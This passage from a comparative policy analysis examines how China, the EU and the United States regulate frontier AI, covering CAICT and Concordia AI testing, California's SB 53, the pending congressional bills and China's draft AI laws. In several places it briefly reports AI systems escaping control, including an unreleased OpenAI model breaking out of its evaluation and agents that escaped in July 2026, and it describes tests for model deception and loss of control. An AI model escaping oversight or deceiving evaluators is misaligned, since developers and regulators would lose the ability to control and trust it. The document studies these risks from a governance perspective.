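Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. The updates can also lead to binding rules quite quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and within another year the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. So far, the quickest follow-up has been on content. The framework has included warnings about weapons and loss of control since its first version in 2024, but they have not led to a test that companies must pass.

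Officials have been talking about those risks much more. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report by about forty Chinese and foreign experts that included weapons misuse, loss of control and a threat to "even human survival", according to AI Safety in China. Xi Jinping, China's leader, spoke of loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says this was his first known mention of the risk specifically about AI. By 10 September the CAC had also flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks, AI Safety in China reported.

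A regulator's warning has some value because companies in China study such signals closely. But a warning doesn't show that the regulator can test for these dangers, and most of the people who can are outside the CAC.

### Testers outside the CAC

The best-known state tester is CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. It launched an AI safety benchmark in 2024 and released version 2.0 in February 2026, adding tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China called the update the most comprehensive overhaul so far.

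Participation is voluntary. CAICT invites companies to register, tests their models and issues certificates, but it usually publishes the results without saying which model got which result. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), in the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, describes a July 2025 round of tests on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two of them high-risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Identifying the two high-risk models would help buyers, as well as regulators deciding what to allow on the market.

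The published tests have been narrower than the benchmark. In 2025 they mainly covered hallucinations and models that write code. CAICT's announced categories for the first half of 2026 include only some of those in version 2.0, and it is not clear when CAICT will run the full set of frontier tests.

In early 2026 CAICT tested AI agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. This is about what one would expect after several years in which rules covered content but hardly any covered actions.

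The other finding concerns DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Safety researchers care about this reasoning because it may reveal that a model is planning to deceive its user. CAICT and the company Ant Group examined R1's reasoning, found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk". They used a new kind of evidence to look for the old problem of sensitive content, which is close to what the misfit argument predicts. However, this is only one test, and CAICT's later benchmark does include deception.

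The Shanghai AI Laboratory probably has the strongest technical skills. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares models on hundreds of benchmarks. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, and made the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, its chair. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the emergency response centre, the police ministry's research institute and a state centre for evaluating security. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had handled AI safety.

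At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Its parent committee's 2026 priorities, published four days later, are more routine: risk grading, measures of companies' safety capabilities, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and data protection. The list does not include weapons or loss of control by name, though work on agents and guardrails would help with both.

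Work on agents has moved fastest, because an agent called OpenClaw became very popular in China early in 2026 and alarmed the cybersecurity authorities. TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. The report identifies 11 threats, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, and proposes eight new standards. Six of these are priorities for the next year or two, including one for testing. Most of the threats are ordinary security problems, which TC260 has experience with.

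### Binding and voluntary tests

| Instrument | Who does the testing | Frontier risks | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model filing, with the 2025 standard | The company, then officials | None named | Needed before a public launch |
| Ethics review, from April 2026 | Committees that review projects and do not test models | Depends on the project | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | Nobody | Weapons misuse, loss of control | Guidance |
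| CAICT's benchmark 2.0 | CAICT, for companies that register | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse | Voluntary |
| Concordia AI's monitoring platform | Concordia AI | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | None |

Of the binding measures, only the ethics rules can apply well before a launch. The industry ministry and nine other institutions issued them on 2 April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they start, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The rules come from the country's research ethics system, not from the algorithm registry. They could apply to a model that the filing rules don't cover because nobody plans to offer it to the public. But a company's own committee decides most cases, and reviewing a project proposal is a poor substitute for testing the finished model.

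Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's main drafters, said in an interview, according to ChinAI, that Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rules depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### Concordia AI's measurements

Concordia AI runs the most useful independent test of Chinese models for frontier risks. Its platform scores Chinese and American models on cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, and repeats the tests over time to show whether newer models are riskier than older ones.

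The first results, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, compare the highest risk index that any model had reached with the highest a year earlier:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index over a year |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

A running maximum can only rise or stay level, so these figures describe the worst model to date, not the typical one. The results by developer are more informative. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low scores throughout. The scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell, at least on cyberattacks. These companies' models were presumably not getting worse at hacking, so the most likely explanation is that their safeguards improved.

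No Chinese rule required these companies to reduce cyber risk, so it is unclear why they did. Perhaps a model that has learned to refuse hundreds of kinds of forbidden questions also becomes more likely to refuse requests for malware, in which case the filing test may have helped by accident. However, CAICT's results on agents are some evidence that refusals don't carry over so easily. The companies may equally have copied foreign practice or wanted foreign customers.

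Later reports are less reassuring. Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The platform had moved to version 2.0 only weeks before, so some of the increase may come from a change in how risk was measured. But models improved a great deal during 2026, so at least some of the increase is probably real.

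Concordia AI's results are more useful to outsiders than CAICT's because it names the model families it tests and does not develop models itself. In the spring of 2026 it joined WG9, which is part of the official system, and this gives it a way to get its methods into a national standard. Until that happens, a company with a bad score faces no legal consequence.

### What visitors to Shanghai concluded in 2026

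*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents two differing impressions that observers had of the 2026 World AI Conference.

Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, found that the authorities still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. People close to the regulators told him this was what "safety" meant in practice. The developers he met treated safety as a matter of compliance and already found the rules burdensome. Some said American limits on chip exports made things worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will skimp on testing.

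Paul Triolo, of the same institute, thought China's network of testers had matured quickly. He thinks foreigners were wrong to keep asking where China's AI safety institute was, because Beijing had spread the work over several bodies. He also saw a weakness in this arrangement, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models that compete with the ones it would evaluate. There is little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether the CAC accepts a filing.

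The model filing already gives officials access to chatbots before launch, so it could supply the access the laboratory lacks. If WG9 added cyberattacks and biological weapons to the standard, and the CAC let the laboratory's engineers do the testing, China would have a binding frontier test without a new law. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

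This is the best case for the capacity argument in China, and it is plausible. But Chinese officials have been examining chatbots before launch since 2023, and in that time the binding test has lost its only reference to frontier risks. Access makes wider testing easier, but it does not make officials want it. In May 2026 a guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the leadership had put AI safety on the agenda without deciding what it thought. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that the delay is partly because many Chinese experts already consider the existing system fairly comprehensive. Accepting dozens of filings a month can easily lead an agency to believe that it has AI under control.

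Graylin therefore describes what officials test now more accurately, but Triolo and Schaefer may turn out to be right about 2027. A new edition of the standard would be the clearest sign that they are. The committee could add questions about weapons to the list fairly quickly, but a real test of capabilities would take longer because the CAC would need people who know how to run one.

### The EU AI Office

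The AI Office in Brussels has nearly the opposite strengths. European law requires tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Office's staff of more than 125 oversees only a few dozen companies. There seems to be no public figure for how many people review filings in China, where more than 1,200 services have completed the procedure.

The Office has much less practice in questioning models. It has been able to evaluate them itself only since August 2026, and most of its publicly known work on frontier models since then has been requesting documents. It did need some expertise to find the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient. Provincial officials in China may have gone through several rounds of testing with the same chatbot, which teaches them how a model behaves when someone tries to make it misbehave. European officials have read more about the right dangers but have probably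 spent less time with the models.

The EU's earlier algorithm rules contributed little directly to testing for cyberattack and biological weapons risks. The recommender-system specialists in Seville are well placed to study a chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression, but the Office has had to recruit or borrow other people for these risks, much as the CAC would have to borrow from Shanghai.

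## Where earlier algorithm rules were missing or were not reused

China and the EU both regulated recommendation algorithms before they regulated large models, so neither case shows what would have happened without the earlier rules. The United States comes closer, because Congress never created a regulator for algorithms. The first American law aimed at frontier developers came from California in 2025. The Netherlands and Britain each set up a public record of algorithms at about the same time as China, but neither used it for frontier AI.

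### American algorithm rules before 2025

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI development. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Biden and Trump administrations both relied mainly on executive orders and guidance, which can change with each election. Congress did, however, pass the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove sexual images published without consent, including AI-generated deepfakes, within 48 hours of a request. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that by June 2026 the Senate had also passed a bill letting victims of such images sue, while a bill against deceptive election deepfakes had only been introduced.

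States and cities wrote most of the other rules. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of software that screens applicants. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

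Researchers from Cornell University and two non-profit organisations checked 391 employers in 2024 and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does.

Colorado went further in May 2024, with a law requiring reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms that influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

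These laws offered little for a frontier law to build on. The duties in New York and Colorado concern decisions about people, so they do not cover a model that nobody yet uses for such decisions. City inspectors also learn nothing about cyberattacks by checking whether employers posted their audits.

### Whom SB 53 covers and what it requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) regulates the company that trains the model. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

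The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Large developers | Other frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and update it every year | Yes | No |
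| Publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model | Yes, including risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Yes, describing the model and its uses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes | No |

The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition includes only incidents in which the model helps with weapons, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

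California requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Chinese filing rules do not cover internal use, and the EU's AI Act may not. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, under a procedure described in California Legislature's *SB 53*.

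California, which has no algorithm regulator, wrote a rule that fits frontier AI better in this respect than either of the two governments that have one. This supports the misfit argument only moderately. California's legislators finished nearly two years after the EU's negotiators, when the use of unreleased models inside companies was already a familiar worry. Their rule may fit better because they had better information, rather than because they were less influenced by earlier rules.

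Incident reporting is weaker. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. But theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may well have fallen outside the definition, although two legal scholars considered it reportable in the EU.

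Critics also doubt that California can check what companies tell it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* presents the same restraint as a strength because it lets the rules follow demonstrated risks.

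Reason's view has some merit for an inexperienced regulator, because a disclosure law needs fewer specialists than a testing regime. But a regulator that only receives documents learns slowly. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to implement the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. They also expect the state's early choices, such as how detailed the frameworks must be, to affect how it manages risk for years. One of them has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. A single hire is weak evidence, but it suggests that California is finding its expertise among frontier AI researchers rather than people who enforced bot or deepfake laws.

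### What SB 53 borrowed

SB 53 took almost nothing from California's rules on bots and deepfakes. Its direct predecessor was SB 1047, a stricter 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53, and asked a group of experts for advice.

The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then rewrote his new bill around the experts' emphasis on transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of the law to the report.

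Much of the rest came from industry practice. A commentary in Lawfare observes that the duties formalise what a few developers, such as Anthropic, already did. The frameworks must also explain how the company uses recognised standards, and Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as an example. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* names the EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models as the closest existing law.

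The California law most similar to SB 53 is a 2024 law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. According to CalMatters' digest of SB 53, the 2024 law also starts on 1 January 2026. Both laws rely on companies publishing information on their own websites, but that approach is so common that it hardly counts as reuse.

The state did reuse an agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires and had no knowledge of algorithms.

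The threshold of 10^26 operations can be traced most clearly from one rule to the next. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 1047 had already copied the number, SB 53 kept it, and a federal law may be the next to use it.

### The bills before Congress

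In December 2024, five senators proposed an AI office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, 2024). The idea became much more prominent in 2026, and by December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, all of which would create a regulator in that department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

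| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Transparency and verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |

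The July version of the FRONTIER Act describes the new regulator most fully. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license private organisations to examine the largest developers. The bill kept California's 10^26 threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It changed the test for "large" developers to revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years. That would include a laboratory with high spending and low revenue, which SB 53 leaves under its lighter requirements. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so a cheap but dangerous model might remain outside the rules.

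The regulator would also keep a public register of large frontier developers, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes would be the first at federal level. This register would list companies, while China's registry lists algorithms and its model filing lists services. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) had argued for regulating at the company level because developers change their models almost weekly and a law about the firm can also cover its research and internal use of AI.

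Ball adds that there are so few of these firms that the law can reach them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". If so, the capacity argument is weaker, because a regulator watching a dozen companies does not need years of practice in processing thousands of filings. It would still need people who can judge what those companies send, which is harder than processing it.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor and the only one that deals directly with AI systems doing AI research. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, more than five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

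Earlier federal drafts would have overridden state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the first, from June, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places just after Illinois legislators passed their own frontier bill. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. None of the December bills would override stronger state laws. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announces the SAFE AI Act and quotes Jacobs calling it "a floor – not a ceiling".

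The Democrats' victory in the November elections probably explains more of this than path dependence does, though the state laws may also have gained defenders and become harder to remove. Resistance also predates SB 53, since the Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

The White House has acted without a new law. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Five Democratic senators complained that the process was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps since April amount to a licensing regime in all but name. Hashim and colleagues seem to agree,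 describing the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of current practice. They also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

CAC officials turned a filing into something close to a licence before any published rule described it. Washington appears to have reached a similar point without an existing filing system, which casts some doubt on the idea that the Chinese registry was an essential foundation.

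### The Dutch and British registers

The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. It was a response to a scandal in which the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Public bodies use the register to describe an algorithm's purpose, legal basis and data, the role of staff in decisions, and any risk assessment.

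The register is far from complete. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 national public bodies were using or testing 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register. The 5% figure somewhat overstates the failure, because some of the unregistered systems were experiments or minor office tools, which mattered less to the register's purpose.

Britain published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, a month before China issued its recommendation rules. Public bodies use this template to describe tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. Each record has a short summary for general readers and a longer part on the tool's data, performance, risks and human oversight. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee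 counted only 33 published records in early 2025. By comparison, China's CAC had published 30 filings within five months of opening its registry.

Neither instrument could easily have become a tool for regulating frontier AI, because each records how the state uses algorithms. If a city council put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about parking permits, the council's entry would describe the chatbot and might name the model behind it, but the model's developer would file nothing. The offices that run these registers have no authority over a private company that trains a model. Conversion, in Mahoney and Thelen's sense, depends on discretion in applying a rule, and a rule about government tools cannot be read to cover a private developer such as OpenAI.

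The British template had also hardly begun to produce increasing returns. By 2023, few people had learned to use it and no company had arranged its records around it, so nobody lost anything when officials dealing with frontier AI ignored it.

In the Netherlands, the AI Act gives supervision of general-purpose models to the AI Office in Brussels, not to a national regulator. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 and recruited researchers from companies and universities to test frontier models. It became one of the world's best-known government testers while the country still had almost no algorithm records. This counts against the argument that capacity comes from earlier algorithm rules, at least for testing skill. But the institute lacked authority over developers, who cooperated voluntarily and could refuse its tests.

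### Time to the first binding duties

China's generative AI measures began to apply eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the EU's duties on general-purpose models after 32 months, and SB 53 after 37 months. The dates are accurate, but the gaps depend on which event one counts.

| | Final text adopted | Duties apply | Officials can enforce them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
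| China | 10 July 2023 (7 months) | 15 August 2023 (8.5 months) | The same day |
| European Union | 13 June 2024 (18.5 months) | 2 August 2025 (32 months) | 2 August 2026 (44 months) |
| California | 29 September 2025 (34 months) | 1 January 2026 (37 months) | The same day |

More than a third of the EU's 32 months came after legislators had finished, because the Act gave companies time to prepare. California was seven months ahead of the EU on enforcement, despite having no algorithm regulator.

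The figures also depend on what counts as a duty. China's deep synthesis rules covered text generators six weeks after ChatGPT's release. Within about four months of the release, Italy's data protection authority used the EU's general privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy until it had made changes. In January 2024, 14 months after the release, the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. That duty lapsed when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Since May 2024, Utah has required some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI.

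Italy and the Commerce Department both acted quickly without relying on an algorithm rule. They had older, broadly worded laws and the authority to apply them to companies.

### Other explanations for the gap

Political systems probably explain most of the difference. The CAC needed no legislative vote, whereas SB 53 needed approval from two legislative chambers and a governor. Disputes like the American one over state laws are also less common in China because, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues point out in *China's AI Policies*, local rules there are invalid if they contradict national ones.

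Priorities mattered too, since a chatbot that might say something forbidden about the party was an urgent problem for Beijing from the start. The CAC also had the advantage of writing its rules before domestic chatbots were widely used, while American legislators were dealing with products that millions of voters already used. Baidu opened ERNIE Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, 16 days after the measures took effect.

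Lobbying may explain part of California's delay. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. If he had signed it, its first duties would have applied in January 2025, 25 months after ChatGPT's release and seven months before the EU's. The veto therefore accounts for 12 of California's 37 months, although nobody can show how far the companies' opposition caused it. Chinese companies also lobbied, but they won a milder text rather than a long delay. Jernite and colleagues describe an American industry where a few dominant firms set the direction and many people assume that the largest developers understand the technology best. That assumption would make a veto easier to justify.

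Once these other factors are counted, the registry explains little of the gap. It may have saved the CAC a few weeks of drafting, but a more exact estimate would be guesswork.

The number of months also doesn't measure how good the duties were. A rough test is whether officials would have heard about the events of July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of the company's own evaluation. A Chinese developer in OpenAI's position would not have had to file anything, and in the EU the answer depends on a disputed exemption. California might have learned something from the summaries on internal use, but probably not from an incident report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the condition that somebody must be hurt and would have given developers 72 hours to report. That bill, which Congress has not passed, does best on this test, and China's rules, the oldest of the four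 sets, do worst.

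## Whether a comprehensive law would replace the layers

China could close the gaps in its filing rules by replacing those rules with a comprehensive AI law, which its government has planned since 2023. A new statute is the most obvious route to displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. If the old layers have become hard to remove, the law is likely to arrive slowly or to keep them.

- June 2023: the State Council lists a draft AI law among those it will send to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body.
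- May 2024: the State Council lists the draft again. The Standing Committee's own plan mentions only preparatory work on "healthy development" of AI.
- May 2025: the State Council's plan no longer lists a draft AI law and speaks only of advancing legislation on the subject.
- May 2026: the State Council promises to speed up "comprehensive" legislation. The Standing Committee asks for research and drafting, with a review as circumstances allow.
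- 3 November 2026: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, promises again to speed up.

*Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, traces the first two years. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes both plans for 2026. The Standing Committee's plan, the latest official timetable, gives no date. Chinese laws usually need three readings, and the committee meets about every two months, so a draft submitted early in 2027 would be unlikely to pass before the second half of that year.

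The committee did not adopt an AI law at the session that ended on 6 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), members adopted three new laws, revised the Water Law, amended 15 other laws and ratified an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would systematically sum up China's existing practice in governing AI while it speeds up work on a comprehensive law. A law drafted this way is unlikely to discard much of that practice.

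### A law that keeps the registry

Legal Daily interviewed two scholars about the plans, and both wanted to build on the present rules. Dai Xin, of Peking University's law school, made the capacity argument that regulating social media, online games and e-commerce had left China with tools it could reuse for AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended writing sector-by-sector rules first and a unified law later. He wants China to improve algorithm filing and security assessment over the next three to five years and, when the time is right, move them into higher-ranking law. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) includes both points in its English excerpts.

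Chinese law ranks statutes passed by the legislature first, then State Council regulations, then ministry rules and local regulations, then guidance documents, according to Wang and colleagues. All three of the CAC's main AI rules are on the third level. Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says that a court can use the generative AI measures to decide how much care a company should have taken, but cannot base a copyright ruling directly on them.

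The low rank creates a bigger problem for the model filing. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let a ministry create a licence through its own rules, so officials who keep a chatbot off the market until its answers improve are doing something very like licensing without the legal basis. A statute could supply that basis, but it would be less convenient for the CAC, because the licensing law also sets deadlines for decisions and requires written reasons for refusals. Companies that now go through repeated testing would get a decision they could challenge in court.

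Moving the filing system into a statute would keep the old duty and put a stronger rule above it, so it would not be displacement. The duty would also be harder to remove than it is now, when the CAC can revise its own rules without a legislative vote. Path dependence in Pierson's strict sense could therefore begin with a comprehensive law.

### What the scholars' drafts would do

Academics have published several complete drafts of an AI law. The drafts have no official standing, but Wang and colleagues point out that experts did a lot to shape China's personal information law, so the drafts are a reasonable guide to the options legislators know about.

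The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its Model AI Law in August 2023 and the second in April 2024. Wang and colleagues call it centralised and precautionary. The first version proposed a national AI office and a "negative list" of AI products and services that could do serious harm. A company would need a permit before developing or offering anything on the list, and only a filing for anything else. Developers of foundation models would have extra duties, including supervision by an independent body made up mostly of outsiders.

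This draft keeps the filing requirement and adds a licensing requirement on top of it. The development permit is the larger change because it would apply to a listed model even if its developer never intended to release it. The present filing rules do not cover such models.

A second group of law professors, including Zhang Linghan, released the Scholarly Draft Proposal in March 2024. Wang and colleagues find it more flexible, with duties that vary by risk. It reserves its heaviest duties for "critical AI", a category that includes foundation models above certain thresholds for computing power, parameter count or use. This test is closer to the EU's compute threshold than to the public-opinion trigger.

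Zhejiang University's draft, published in the autumn of 2026, moves furthest from the old categories. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) describes a text of 99 articles, cut down from 174 after visits to more than twenty companies. Sun Xiaoxia, the legal scholar who presented it, thinks that risk comes from a mismatch between three things, each of which the draft grades:

1. what the system can do by itself, in four levels, judged by its autonomy, its access to tools and its ability to run continuously;
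2. how reliable its judgement is, in four levels, judged by accuracy, security and whether people can take over;
3. how much the task matters, in three levels, judged by who could be harmed, how badly and whether anyone could undo the harm.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can run all day and move money, so it scores high on the first scale. If it often fails to notice forged invoices, it scores low on the second. The task scores high on the third because it involves large sums. The company would have to limit the agent or give it easier work, but an agent with the same defects might be acceptable for sorting holiday photos. Sun says a system's fixed category is not enough to decide whether it should do a particular task. The draft requires a new assessment when the system or the task changes.

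| Draft | What brings the heaviest duties | Effect on the filing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model AI Law, 2023 | A place on the negative list | Keeps it for ordinary AI, adds permits for the rest |
| Scholarly Draft Proposal, 2024 | "Critical AI", including large foundation models | Probably narrows the burden by concentrating duties on fewer systems |
| Zhejiang University, 2026 | A mismatch between ability, reliability and task | Probably narrows it, through graded access |

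The last entry is an inference. Sun did not mention the registry in the interview, but Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) reports that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance and too many procedures before launch.

None of the three appears to replace the layers entirely. Applying the Zhejiang draft to frontier models unchanged would also repeat the problem that the EU's negotiators had with "intended purpose", because the draft assesses a system against a task and a general-purpose model in a laboratory has no particular task. But the draft does cover research and testing, and its first scale would capture the abilities that worried people about the agents that escaped in July 2026.

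These drafts matter for the ambitious version of the misfit argument, which requires that legislators had a better design available when they chose. By 2024 Chinese legislators had two proposals that singled out foundation models. If they now pass a law that only raises the algorithm filing to a higher legal rank, they will have kept the old categories despite knowing of alternatives. It is less certain that the alternatives are better. Sun admits that nobody has yet worked out how to test a system's reliability for this purpose, or how large a mismatch has to be before it counts.

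### Who gains from the present layers

The CAC has the most to lose from a comprehensive law. It runs the registry, the model filing and the list of approved services, and a national AI office of the kind in the Model AI Law could take over all three. But the CAC would gain if the law named it as the regulator.

The NDRC is the agency that most often publicly promises the law. The Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that the NDRC had become a central coordinator of AI policy after ChatGPT, challenging the CAC's dominance. The NDRC signed the generative AI measures second, ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures indicates influence. An AI law led by the NDRC, the state planner, would probably focus more on growth than one led by the CAC, the internet regulator. Procuratorate Daily describes departments as usually protecting their own interests in Chinese rule-making,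 but a comprehensive law needs them to agree on how to divide authority. The CAC needed no such agreement for the model filing. Veto players are therefore stronger for a comprehensive law, and the grid predicts layering.

Companies that have already filed have divided interests. They complain about the procedures, but they have already met the expense of complying, which new entrants still face. They would benefit most from a simpler law that recognises existing filing numbers and lose most from a new licence that makes them start again, so they have good reason to support reform but oppose replacing the existing system.

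Firms that sell compliance work also benefit from the registry. In August 2026 the law firm Jincheng Tongda published *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide for companies that add a large model to customer service or marketing and assume they can launch at once. In July an advertisement on China.com for a data lawyer warned of two approaching filing deadlines and offered help with algorithm filing, model filing and data exports. The advertisement is good evidence that lawyers now sell filing as a service, though not of what the deadlines are. These firms are probably the registry's weakest defenders, because their lawyers can learn new forms and a new law would bring in plenty of clients.

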